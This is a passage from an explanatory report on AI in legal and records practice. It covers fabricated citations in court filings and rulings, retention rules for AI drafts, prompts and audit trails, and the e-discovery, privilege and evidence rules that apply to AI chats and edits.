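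A UK tracker of AI hallucinations and fake citations reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases on 28 October 2026 (Lee, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism separately searched judgments and found at least 25 cases in England and Wales in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems (Bot Mutiny, *England and Wales Courts*, 2026).

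In one of the 25, a police officer gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of interviews with a victim's mother and asked for the "most tear-jerking" statement possible, to secure the highest sentence. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. A citation check would not have found the problem, because it did not involve citations.

### When the error is in the ruling

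A judge can reject a fake citation that one side uses to support its argument in a brief, but a fake citation in a ruling becomes part of the court's reason for its decision.

In July 2025, two US federal judges withdrew rulings that contained errors. Julien Neals, in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit in an opinion with invented quotations and misreported case outcomes. A lawyer pointed out the errors in a letter. Henry Wingate, in Mississippi, had temporarily blocked a state law on diversity programmes in an order that named people who were not parties to the case. In letters published that October, Neals said an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate said a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both said the documents had gone out before the usual review.

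Wingate replaced his order with a corrected one, and the original disappeared from the public docket, the court's official list of filings and orders. The state's lawyers asked him to restore it, arguing that an appeals court would need the complete record, but he refused.

The rules aren't very clear on this situation. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 60(a) lets judges correct clerical mistakes in an order, but it doesn't specify whether the mistaken version must stay visible. Rule 79(b) requires the clerk to keep a copy of every final judgment and appealable order, but temporary restraining orders like Wingate's are usually not appealable.

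Deleting the faulty order prevents the public from seeing what the judge changed, and the original was binding on the state for a while. One reasonable argument for deletion is that a lawyer or an AI research tool might find the order and cite it as law, but the court can prevent most of that by stamping "withdrawn" on every page and linking to the replacement. Doctors have to leave the original text readable when they correct a signed note, and it is hard to see why courts should have a lower standard.

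Charlotin's list includes similar errors elsewhere. In May 2026, Georgia's Supreme Court set aside a trial court's order in *Payne v. State* after finding invented and misrepresented cases, and suspended a prosecutor from appearing before it for six months (Charlotin). In US trial courts, the winning side often drafts a proposed order for the judge to sign, so a fake citation in the draft can easily end up in the ruling. In April, a Québec court annulled an arbitrator's award because the award relied on authorities that did not exist.

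Setting a ruling aside helps the parties but doesn't prevent future errors. California has tried to prevent them with Rule of Court 10.430, which Daily Journal mentions as part of the state's response to AI. The rule requires courts that let their judges or staff use generative AI to adopt a policy on its use.

### Would disclosure, certificates or automated checks help?

The simplest proposal is to make lawyers disclose that they used AI. Disclosure would prompt the other side to check the citations more carefully, but it would not establish whether they are correct. As AI becomes part of word processors and search engines, nearly every brief would carry the same notice, and readers would soon ignore it. A lawyer who used AI to polish two sentences would make the same disclosure as one who let a chatbot write everything. Some people will also deny using AI even when a judge asks them directly,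 as the lawyers in *Lnu* did.

Requiring disclosure of AI use makes more sense for people who have already been caught using fabricated citations. The court in *Lnu* required the lawyers' firm to certify its AI use and citation checks in its filings for two years.

A certificate that the authorities exist addresses the problem more directly, because it applies however the lawyer found them. Florida has adopted court rules that will require verification that the authorities in filings "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered requiring everyone to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a person had checked its output. It dropped the idea after receiving 13 comments, many of which argued that lawyers already had a duty to file accurate information.

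That objection is persuasive for lawyers. A lawyer who ignores what their signature already certifies under Rule 11 may well sign a second certificate without reading it. A certificate could be more useful for people without lawyers, who file most of the known fake citations in the US. Many have probably never heard of Rule 11, and a question above the signature about whether they have found and read each case would at least show them what to do.

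Automated checks don't depend on anyone's honesty. The Free Law Project, a US non-profit, offers software that compares citations with more than 18 million in its database and flags those it can't find. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that the software can show that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument. The software also flags genuine cases that are missing from its database, so a flagged citation needs further checking.

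The nine faulty citations in *Athena* show roughly what each kind of check can catch. Only one of the cited cases was invented, so a perfect existence check would have flagged one citation. Four others were real cases with invented quotations, which software could have caught by searching each decision for the quoted words. The remaining four were real cases that did not support the points in the brief. Somebody would have to read the cases, or at least the relevant pages, to find those errors.

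AI research tools can help with that reading, but they are unreliable for the final check. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 study in which leading legal research tools gave false or unsupported answers 17% to 33% of the time. Those tools have since improved, but in *Farris*, a tool designed for lawyers still produced three invented quotations.

When a lawyer uses AI to polish a brief, the safest order is to polish first and then check every quotation against the decisions themselves. If the lawyer checks the quotations and then asks ChatGPT to improve the style, it may change wording that the lawyer has already verified. If the lawyer edits the brief again after this check, comparing it with the checked version will show whether any quotation has changed.

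## Records-management rules: what must be kept when AI writes or edits

Comparing a document with an earlier version works only if someone has kept that version. In government agencies and regulated industries, records-management rules determine what staff must keep and for how long. These rules generally protect the finished document well, but many let staff delete the drafts and prompts used to produce it.

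### Four qualities and one memo

Under the ISO standard on records management, a record should have authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. Suppose Elena Ortiz, an engineer at a US federal agency, inspects a dam and finds cracks in two of its six gates. She writes a memo recommending repairs and asks an AI assistant to shorten it. The assistant changes "cracks in two of the six gates" to "cracks in the gates", and Ortiz files the memo without noticing.

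The memo is authentic because Ortiz inspected the dam, approved the text and filed it on the date shown. It also has integrity because the assistant changed only a draft. It would lose its integrity if someone had an AI tidy the filed copy next year and saved the result over the original.

A record is reliable if readers can trust it as a full and accurate account of the facts. The memo is not reliable, because a reader would assume that all six gates are cracked.

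A record is usable if people can find it, open it and connect it to the work it came from. The memo is usable if Ortiz files it with the inspection photographs, but it may not be if she leaves it in a chat window.

A memo with a serious error can therefore have three of the four qualities, and the filing system can't detect that the fourth is missing. Ortiz's own draft would reveal the mistake, if the agency still has that draft.

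### Drafts and retention schedules

A retention schedule lists the kinds of record an organisation holds, how long to keep each kind and what to do with it afterwards. An agency might keep dam inspection memos for as long as the dam stands and parking requests for a year.

A record's retention period depends on what the record contains and what people use it for. In June 2024, Washington State Archives advised agencies that this also applies to generative AI, so AI records have no separate retention period. The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) took the same approach in August 2026. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* applies the schedule for emails to an email written with AI, and the schedule for reports to a report written with AI.

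Schedules apply only to records. Under US federal law, information is a record only if an agency made or received it in the course of public business and has preserved it, or has good reason to, because of its value as evidence or information. Whether something qualifies depends partly on whether staff relied on it in a decision, circulated it or put it into an agency system. Rough notes and preliminary drafts that nobody circulated are often not records, in which case staff can delete them without consulting a schedule.

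A record is "transitory" if an agency needs it for less than 180 days, and not for financial or legal reasons. Staff can delete it when they have finished with it. A record that staff used to create a later one is "intermediary", and they can delete it once the later one exists.

Ortiz's own draft is probably not a record if nobody else saw it. If she had sent it to a colleague for comment, it might be an intermediary record. Either way, the agency could probably delete it as soon as she filed the shortened memo. The error in the memo could then stay on file for decades after the draft that would reveal it was deleted.

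### Prompts, chat logs and meeting summaries

NARA treats a prompt as a likely record if someone saves it in an agency system and either circulates it or uses it for official purposes. For example, an agency may require staff to keep their prompts when they use AI to search for documents requested under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), because the agency may later have to describe the search in a formal declaration. An agency has not necessarily "received" text that is stored only on ChatGPT's or Claude's servers.

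The guidance gives two examples involving chat logs. In the first, an employee explores topics for a white paper with the AI's logging switched on, then changes the assignment and never uses the answers. Her log is probably not a record. In the second, a security department suspects an employee of misusing resources. The log of that person's AI use becomes a record once the department captures it and relies on it in an investigation.

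This test is hard to apply in time. People often discover only months after a conversation that they need the log, and by then the software may already have deleted it. If a dispute about the dam gates begins in September, the agency may find that nobody had a duty under this guidance to keep Ortiz's March conversation. Some products also let users switch logging off. As William Fischer, NARA's chief records officer, points out in the covering memo, the guidance doesn't cover privacy or the duty to produce electronic evidence in lawsuits, so an agency can follow it and still break another rule.

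AI meeting summaries are likely records if staff circulate them or use them as the official account of the meeting, while notes that one person keeps as a reminder are not. A tool that automatically emails its summary to everyone who attended could create a record before anyone has checked it. State Records of South Australia warns that even one misplaced punctuation mark can change how a reader understands the summary.

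### Where other archives differ

The National Archives of Australia updated its guidance in September 2026. The guidance uses a broader definition, under which all AI-generated content that a federal agency creates or receives is a record. Agencies can still delete most of this content as "normal administrative practice", the Australian term for routine disposal of low-value material.

| Material | US federal agencies | Australian federal agencies |
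|---|---|---|
| AI draft | Often not a record if nobody circulated or relied on it | A record; keep it if it contributed substantially to an important document |
| Prompt | A likely record if saved in an agency system and used officially | Keep it if it helps explain an AI output that the agency is keeping |
| Chat log | Usually not a record until the agency captures and uses it | Usually low value; delete it after a set period |
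| Meeting summary or transcript | A likely record if circulated or used as the official account | For routine meetings, delete the draft transcript once the minutes are final |

The two systems give much the same result for a chatbot's suggestions about a lunch invitation, but they differ more on important documents. In Australia, the AI's version of the dam memo could count as a "major draft". The agency might also have to keep the prompt and the text that Ortiz supplied, and anyone who compared that text with the draft would find the missing number.

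Australia also requires agencies to label AI transcripts that they file without review. The title or notes should state that AI generated the transcript and that its content is unconfirmed. The archives see a greater need to keep activity logs and the agent's instructions when agencies use AI agents, which can act without step-by-step direction, but they haven't yet issued specific rules.

The weakness of the Australian approach is that it relies on staff to recognise which drafts matter. Ortiz thinks the assistant only shortened her memo, so she has little reason to save the longer version.

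The UK National Archives does not appear to have published comparable guidance on AI-generated records. In May 2025 the minister Feryal Clark told Parliament that government use of AI falls under the general code of practice on records, issued under section 46 of the Freedom of Information Act 2000, according to Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector* (2025). That leaves each department to decide how to handle prompts.

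Some American authorities are much stricter than NARA. In King County, Washington, prompts and results are public records if they relate to county business, so retention rules apply to them and the public can request them. A US Army memo of August 2025 requires system owners to retain all user interactions with AI tools, including prompts, as official records (ExecutiveGov). NARA's later guidance allows such a policy because each agency decides what its own work requires. An Army engineer and an engineer at a civilian agency could therefore have quite different duties to keep a chatbot's answer to the same question.

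### The FDA's audit-trail rule

Drug manufacturers must meet a much stricter standard. The US Food and Drug Administration's Part 11, written in 1997, governs electronic records that the agency's other rules require. Section 11.10, *Controls for closed systems* (eCFR), covers systems where the organisation responsible for the records also controls access.

Suppose a technician at a tablet factory records a drying temperature of 68°C at 10:04, and at 10:31 someone changes it to 58°C. The system must automatically log both actions with the date and time, so the technician can't write the log entry or choose its time. The original 68°C must remain readable. The company must keep this log for at least as long as the temperature record and let the agency read and copy it.

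To support the audit trail, the section also requires the company to restrict who can alter or sign a record, and to test that the system performs consistently and can detect altered records. The company must also have written policies that hold people responsible for actions taken under their electronic signatures, so a supervisor who signs an AI-drafted report can't blame the software for its contents.

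If Ortiz had worked under this rule and saved her draft in a compliant system before using the assistant, the trail would have preserved "two of the six gates". But if she had done all the editing in a separate chat window and uploaded only the result, the system's first entry would already have contained the error.

In 2003 guidance, the FDA said it would interpret Part 11 narrowly and did not intend to enforce its audit-trail, validation, retention and copying requirements in the situations the guidance describes. Companies must still follow the underlying manufacturing and research rules, which have their own recordkeeping requirements.

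Under more recent FDA guidance for clinical trials, the audit trail should link each piece of data to its originator, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Use of Part 11 Electronic Systems, Records* (2024). The passage concerns digital health technologies, such as wearable sensors, but similar links would be useful for AI text. A document system that recorded the originator of each sentence could list the assistant as the source of "cracks in the gates" and Ortiz as the person who accepted it.

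In April 2026, the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, which had told inspectors that it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records. The agency objected because firms must review such documents for accuracy and compliance (PharmTech, 2026). An audit trail would not have prevented this problem, and a complete log of unreviewed AI text would have been evidence against the company. A lawyer quoted in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) says the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

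### Europe's draft rules for drug makers

The EU's closest equivalent to Part 11 is Annex 11 of its guide to good manufacturing practice. In July 2025, the European Commission and PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, published a draft revision of Annex 11 that is more detailed than Part 11. The software vendor Scilife notes that the 2011 version remains in force until a revision replaces it.

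Under the draft, the trail must show who made a change, the old and new values, and the time. The software must also prompt the user for the reason, which section 11.10 does not require. No user can edit the trail. Only an administrator with no role in manufacturing can switch it off, and doing so creates an entry. Someone who wasn't involved in the work must review the trail, normally before the factory releases the batch.

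The draft rule on signatures could be especially useful with AI. It would require a system either to prevent changes to a signed record or to make the record appear unsigned after a change. If an assistant altered one number in a signed report, the report would then appear unsigned, and someone would have to look at it again.

The draft still assumes that people make the changes, because it requires the trail to log "all manual user interactions". A person's click to accept an AI edit clearly counts, but it is less clear that the rule covers edits by an AI agent that corrects 40 reports overnight. A stated reason may not help much either, because "shortened for clarity" would be an honest explanation of the edit to the dam memo.

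PIC/S's *Annex 22*, a companion draft on AI, would avoid some of these problems by keeping generative AI and language models out of "critical" applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. Those applications could use only AI that always gives the same output for the same input. In other applications, a qualified person would have to make sure that the output suits its purpose.

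Draft Annex 22 treats human review of the AI it allows as a process that can fail. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, it has to monitor how consistently that person performs and keep records of the review. Bhandari (2026), in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, gives an example of such a failure. A drug company used AI to rate the risk of manufacturing problems, and its quality team approved each rating. A later review of several months of results showed that one site never received a high rating, although some of its problems deserved one. The model had learned from a different kind of factory.

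The same thing could happen with AI editing. If an assistant slightly softens the warnings in every inspection memo, each memo may look fine on its own. The agency could find the pattern only by comparing many drafts with their final versions, which it can't do if it has deleted the drafts.

Neither annex was final in late 2026. The Annex 11 draft drew about 2,900 comments. Paris (2026) reported in *European GMP Regulations* in April that regulators expected to finish reviewing them over the summer. A work plan summarised by GMP Publishing had targeted the fourth quarter of 2026 for the revision. Annex 22 drew about 1,300 comments and was still a consultation draft on 4 November, according to Bhandari. The European Medicines Agency's June minutes (EMA, 2026) put Annex 22's publication in early 2027.

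The exclusion of language models may be dropped. Many commenters wanted rules based on the risk of each use instead of a ban on a technology, and GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that the agency is reassessing its position. The agency held a workshop on the question on 30 June and 1 July. A risk-based rule would be more flexible but would make the audit trail more important, because language models could then write or edit records that affect patients.

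### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act has rules on logging and on marking AI text, but they do little to preserve the history of an ordinary document.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. Companies generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The article doesn't specifically require the logs to contain the text before and after an edit.

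It also applies only to high-risk uses, such as helping judges interpret facts and law or helping employers choose staff. Even in those fields, an AI tool that only improves the wording of a finished draft can fall outside the high-risk category. The Act's introductory notes give this as an example of a lower-risk use. That assessment is optimistic, because a change of wording can easily remove a condition from a contract.

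Lawmakers have postponed the Act's high-risk rules. According to IntuitionLabs, a technology vendor, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include courts and employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires companies that provide text-generating AI to mark its output in a form that software can detect. AI is exempt if it only assists with standard editing, or if it doesn't substantially alter what the user supplied or its meaning. A spelling checker clearly qualifies. An assistant that shortens a memo probably does too, unless it changes the meaning, for example by reporting six cracked gates instead of two. Whether the exemption applies can therefore depend on a change that neither the user nor the company knows about. Where a mark is required, it shows that AI produced the text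 but not which words it changed.

A separate part of Article 50 requires organisations to disclose when AI has generated or altered text that they publish to inform the public about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. For example, a city would have to label an AI-written flood notice that nobody had reviewed. Contracts, clinical notes and internal memos are rarely published for this purpose, so the duty seldom applies to them.

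Most of the Act's other rules, including the transparency duties, applied from 2 August 2026. The Commission had proposed giving products already on the market until February 2027 to add machine-readable marks, so a buyer should ask which deadline applies to an older tool. In July 2026 the Commission published guidelines on the transparency duties, with examples of the exceptions (RAPS's *European Commission publishes guideline on transparency obligations under AI Act*).

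### The case against keeping everything

Keeping every draft, prompt and log would prevent missing evidence but create other problems. The law firm Jones Walker points out that a single request to an AI office assistant can leave behind a prompt, the source documents it retrieved, an answer, system logs and metadata.

Most of the burden of keeping this material comes from searching it. Suppose an agency has 5,000 employees who each send an AI assistant 20 prompts a day, 220 days a year. That makes 22 million exchanges. If a freedom of information request matches one in every thousand, someone has to review 22,000 exchanges. At a minute each, that takes about 367 hours, or roughly nine working weeks. The National Archives of Australia warns that keeping too much slows such requests significantly and makes the important records harder to find.

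Privacy is a stronger objection. People paste medical details, complaints about colleagues and confidential contracts into AI assistants. A complete log therefore collects material that the organisation would otherwise store separately under tighter controls, and anyone who steals the log gets all of it. The log also shows an employer what each employee had to ask about. Some common assistants keep these logs permanently unless an administrator changes the setting, so an organisation may be building such a collection without having decided to.

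Keeping drafts also creates legal risk. Suppose the assistant had added a false sentence to the dam memo, claiming that the agency had known about the cracks for years, and Ortiz had deleted it. If the draft survives, a lawyer suing the agency could present that sentence as an admission. That is still a poor reason to delete everything, because the same draft would show that the AI wrote the sentence and Ortiz removed it. Once an agency expects a lawsuit, it also has to suspend routine deletion of relevant material.

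People may also write less freely if they know that others can read their drafts. Ortiz would be sensible to ask an AI what a critic would attack in her memo. If that conversation would become a public record, she may not ask, or she may ask on her own phone, where the agency keeps no record. It is hard to know how often this happens, but a strict retention rule that drives staff to personal accounts could leave less evidence than a moderate one.

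These objections are much stronger for chat logs than for drafts of important documents. An agency could delete Ortiz's exploratory questions after a few weeks and still keep her draft, the version the assistant returned and the memo she filed. As plain text, three versions of a 1,000-word memo take up about 20 kilobytes and contain little private information that isn't in the filed memo.

The system should save AI drafts automatically for documents such as safety inspections and benefits decisions, because the author may not know that anything has gone wrong. California's law on AI-assisted police reports already partly follows this approach, since it requires the first AI draft to be kept as long as the official report. For other records, a shorter period might be enough, as long as the drafts are kept until after the deadline for challenging the final document.

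## E-discovery and proof in court: showing what an AI changed

Once a company can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, US law requires it to keep material that may be relevant, even if its retention schedule would otherwise let it delete that material. Each side can then demand relevant electronic evidence from the other, a process called e-discovery. Someone who suspects that the other side's AI assistant changed a document may have no other way to find out.

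Suppose the supply contract that Dana Reyes edited on 12 November 2026 leads to a dispute. The customer's copy makes payment due after the customer receives a compliant invoice, while the supplier's copy makes it due after delivery. The two copies are otherwise identical, and each side insists it has the version they both signed.

### From the first complaint to the exchange of evidence

EDRM, an industry group, publishes the standard model of e-discovery. It has more stages, but the main steps are preservation, collection, review and production.

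The duty to preserve evidence starts before anyone files a claim. The Sedona Conference, a research institute whose guidelines US courts often cite, says it begins when a party has notice of a "credible probability" of litigation. An angry email from the customer could be enough. The supplier should then switch off automatic deletion and send everyone involved a litigation hold, which is an instruction to keep relevant material.

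AI makes this harder because the evidence is in more places and may not last long. Reyes's prompts might be in a mailbox, in a browser, or on a vendor's server that deletes them within 30 days. Reyes probably wouldn't think of a browser if the hold letter mentioned only "documents and emails." *Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) advises lawyers to name chat histories in hold letters and to ask which employees use AI tools, including notetakers and drafting assistants that run in the background.

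At the collection step, specialists copy the files with their metadata intact, so Reyes shouldn't just paste the chat into a Word document. A useful collection would include the prompts, the outputs, the files the assistant worked on and the contract's version history, because a prompt like "tidy this clause" proves little without the clause itself. If an AI agent made the edit, the collection would also include the log of each tool the agent used.

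Lawyers then review the material for relevance and legal privilege before producing it, which means giving it to the other side. This review can be very expensive. Susskind describes a ruling that the New York Times did not have to produce records of its own AI use in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The newspaper would have had to review more than 80,000 log entries. The court estimated that this would take over 1,300 hours, or about a minute per entry, and cost more than $1 million. The court also found that the logs weren't relevant to the central issue.

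A request for everything the supplier's staff typed into an AI assistant last year would probably fail for similar reasons, but one limited to Reyes's prompts about one clause on one afternoon is much easier to justify.

### When the assistant has deleted the chat

Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) applies only when electronic information is lost because a party that should have preserved it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and the information can't be restored or replaced. If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice". The harshest penalties require a finding that the party intended to deprive the other side of the information. The court may then presume that the lost material was unfavourable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must do the same, dismiss the case or enter a default judgment.

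Suppose the supplier's assistant deletes every chat after 30 days, so Reyes's conversation disappears on 12 December. If the customer first complains in January, and nobody had reason to expect a dispute before then, the supplier has probably done nothing wrong. Rule 37(e) does not penalize routine deletion before the duty to preserve begins.

If the customer complains on 1 December, the supplier has 11 days to save the chat. Suppose it sends a general hold letter, nobody checks the assistant's settings, and the chat disappears. The customer could argue that a reasonable company would have checked. The supplier might still avoid a penalty if it finds the same exchange in Reyes's browser or in a log on its own server.

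If no copy exists, the judge could let the customer tell the jury about the missing chat, or stop the supplier from claiming that Reyes asked only for a shorter payment period. Under the rule's 2015 committee note, even gross negligence would not justify a default judgment. The supplier would be in much more trouble if Reyes had cleared the browser history the day after the complaint. A court might also find intent if a manager knew about the deletion date and chose to let it pass.

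Prejudice may be hard to judge because nobody knows what the lost chat contained. The rule lets the judge decide which side must prove prejudice. The Sedona Conference's closest guidance is probably its 2021 commentary on messaging apps that delete messages automatically. It recommends reasonable and proportionate preservation, which is a sensible standard for chatbots too.

### The OpenAI preservation order

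Courts can also order an AI company to keep conversations it would normally delete. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in late 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations later joined. The plaintiffs wanted ChatGPT's output logs as evidence of how it used their work.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Wang ordered OpenAI to "preserve and segregate all output log data" that it would otherwise delete (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The news organisations had first raised the deletion of output logs that January. OpenAI formally objected that the order overrode the privacy choices of hundreds of millions of users without evidence to justify it (*The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation*, 2025).

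Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights* reports that the court refused within days to reconsider or narrow the preservation order. The two sides later negotiated an end to it. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from saving new logs as of 26 September 2025 but required it to keep those it had already saved.

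For more than four months, a user could delete a ChatGPT conversation and OpenAI would still keep the output. A company in an unrelated contract dispute shouldn't rely on those logs as a backup, because OpenAI set them aside for the copyright case.

The dispute then moved from keeping the logs to handing them over. According to Susskind, Wang ordered OpenAI in December 2025 to produce millions of anonymised logs, and a district judge upheld the order on 5 January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that in March Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million output logs from before it introduced a filter against reproducing protected text. She put off deciding whether to sanction OpenAI.

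On 9 July the news organisations again asked for sanctions against OpenAI. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) quotes a lawyer for the Daily News accusing the company of "hiding and destroying evidence". According to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*, the motion alleges that the company deleted ChatGPT logs and concealed for two years that it had tools to search them.

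### Are AI chats privileged?

A party may still be able to withhold a relevant chat if it is privileged. Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between clients and lawyers made to seek or give legal advice. The work product doctrine protects material prepared for a lawsuit.

The best-known ruling on AI chats is Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*. Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million, used Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence after receiving a grand jury subpoena. His lawyers had not directed him to do this, but he later shared the reports with them. The FBI found about 31 of these documents when it searched his home.

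Judge Jed Rakoff ruled on 10 February that prosecutors could read Heppner's chats with Claude, and gave his reasons a week later. Claude is not a lawyer, so the chats were not communications between lawyer and client. They were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect them, train on them and disclose them to others, including regulators. Sharing the chats with his lawyers afterwards did not make them privileged. The work product doctrine didn't apply either, because Heppner had acted on his own and the documents didn't reflect his lawyers' strategy.

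Rakoff left open whether the result would differ if a lawyer directs the client to use the AI, since the software might then resemble an expert working for the lawyer. WLF (2026), a commentary from the Washington Legal Foundation, notes that he also didn't decide what happens when lawyers use AI themselves, or when the tool is not open to the public.

A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan reached a different result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, and protected Warner's ChatGPT material. The two decisions are easier to reconcile than they may seem, because Warner was representing herself and the civil rule on work product expressly covers material that a party prepares. NDNY-FCBA's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* also contrasts the rulings and, as its full title indicates, favours Rakoff's view of privilege.

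Neither ruling gives much protection to an ordinary contract edit. If Reyes asked the assistant to tidy a clause in November, when nobody expected a lawsuit, the work product doctrine wouldn't apply. Attorney-client privilege might cover a prompt that repeated the client's confidential instructions, but Reyes's lawyer would have to argue that it did and explain how the AI service handled the data.

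Courts also restrict what people may give to an AI during a lawsuit. *Morgan v. V2X, Inc. Decision Sets Precedent on AI Disclosure in Discovery* (Smith, 2026) describes a ruling that barred parties from putting confidential material into AI tools unless the provider's contract prohibits training on it. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports a later ruling, from 2 December. Alan Tillman, who was defending himself in a trademark case brought by Airbnb, gave OpenAI's Codex access to a folder of Airbnb's confidential files without first certifying the required safeguards in writing. He argued that he had uploaded nothing because the files stayed on his own drive. The judge ruled that giving the agent access was enough to violate the court's protective order.

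Protective orders like these often require deletion, but the duty to preserve requires keeping evidence of what the AI did. A lawyer who uses AI on the other side's files should therefore export the conversation to secure storage before the service deletes it.

### An expert witness's missing prompts

Experts who testify in federal court must disclose the basis for their opinions. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) describes a Connecticut case that shows what can go wrong when an expert's team uses AI without saving every prompt.

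The Conservation Law Foundation sued over a Shell fuel terminal in New Haven and hired Naomi Oreskes, a Harvard historian of science, as an expert. Her research assistant used GPT-4o to filter documents for her to read. The foundation told Shell that no "experimental prompts" had been stored.

In November 2026 Judge Vernon Oliver upheld an order to disclose all the prompts an expert witness and her team had used to produce her report. He reasoned that prompts used to choose which documents an expert reads are part of the basis for her opinion. The foundation has until 18 December to comply, but there is no complete record of the prompts. Without the missing ones, Shell can't fully test whether the AI was steered away from documents that would have helped Shell's case.

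The parties had agreed in August 2024 on which expert materials to exchange, but their agreement didn't mention AI. Anyone writing such an agreement now should require the expert's team to save every prompt, the answer to it and the model's name from the start.

### Getting both contracts into evidence

Before a jury can consider a document, the party offering it has to authenticate it. Federal Rule of Evidence 901 requires only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the document is what the party says it is. The customer's manager could testify that one copy is the signed contract, and Reyes could say the same about the other. The judge might well admit both and let the jury decide which is the signed contract.

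A party can also authenticate computer output under Rule 901(b)(9), with evidence that the process or system behind it produces an accurate result. Rule 902(13) lets a qualified person provide this evidence in a written certificate instead of testifying. The supplier could authenticate the log of Reyes's edits with a certificate from its IT manager, after giving the customer notice and a chance to challenge it.

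*On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses a proposal to abolish the rule on the grounds that it confuses authenticity with reliability. A committee memo warned that abolishing it could make simple machine records harder to authenticate.

Rule 902(14) deals with copies. An examiner copies the contract from Reyes's laptop, computes a hash value for the original and for the copy, and certifies that the two values match. With a modern algorithm, the chance of two different files having the same value by accident is negligible.

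The match proves that the copy is exact, but not that the file on the laptop is the contract the parties signed. If the assistant had already removed the invoice condition, the altered file and its copy would still match. A hash value recorded at signing would be much more useful.

Two copies of a contract can have different hash values even when their text is identical, because saving a Word file again may change its metadata, and therefore its hash. An examiner who finds a mismatch still has to compare the text.

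### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Expert witnesses have to show that their methods are reliable, but the federal rules don't clearly require this when someone offers an AI's conclusion without an expert. In an example quoted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin says that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator.

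Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* covers its early history. The federal evidence rules committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish the draft, with the Justice Department dissenting, and accepted public comments until 16 February 2026.

The committee has not adopted the rule. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the members revised it in May but decided to consult experts before publishing it again. The revised draft covers AI output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person. The party offering it would have to show that:

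- it will help the judge or jury;
- it rests on sufficient facts or data;
- it comes from reliable principles and methods;
- it reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case.

The party would normally need an expert to explain the system and would have to notify the other side. Under the draft note, courts should also consider "what records the system keeps, what is deleted", and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. That would give companies a practical reason to keep better AI logs.

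Rule 707 would not usually apply to an AI-edited contract, because the contract is evidence of an agreement and not an AI's expert opinion. The rule probably would apply if the customer offered a program's conclusion that the disputed clause was "92% likely" to be AI-written. The customer would then have to show that the program works on short contract clauses, and test results on student essays would not be enough.

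Supporters argue that courts already face the problem. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association told the committee that parties are now offering AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Some critics feared that a new rule would encourage this. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

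Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association considers the rule redundant because existing rules on experts already handle sophisticated computer analysis. Others objected to the original term, "machine-generated evidence". WLF (2026) argued in a February comment that, taken literally, the term would cover a computer printout. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, which answers that objection but leaves judges to decide which software counts as AI.

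Bellin prefers hearsay law, which restricts the use of statements made outside court. The committee thinks hearsay law probably doesn't fit, because its usual remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. Supporters of Rule 707 seem to have the better argument about whether a gap exists, since the Bar Association's answer works only if an expert testifies or a judge applies the expert rules anyway.

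Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is unlikely to take effect soon. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's work on AI rules, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

### The deepfake proposal

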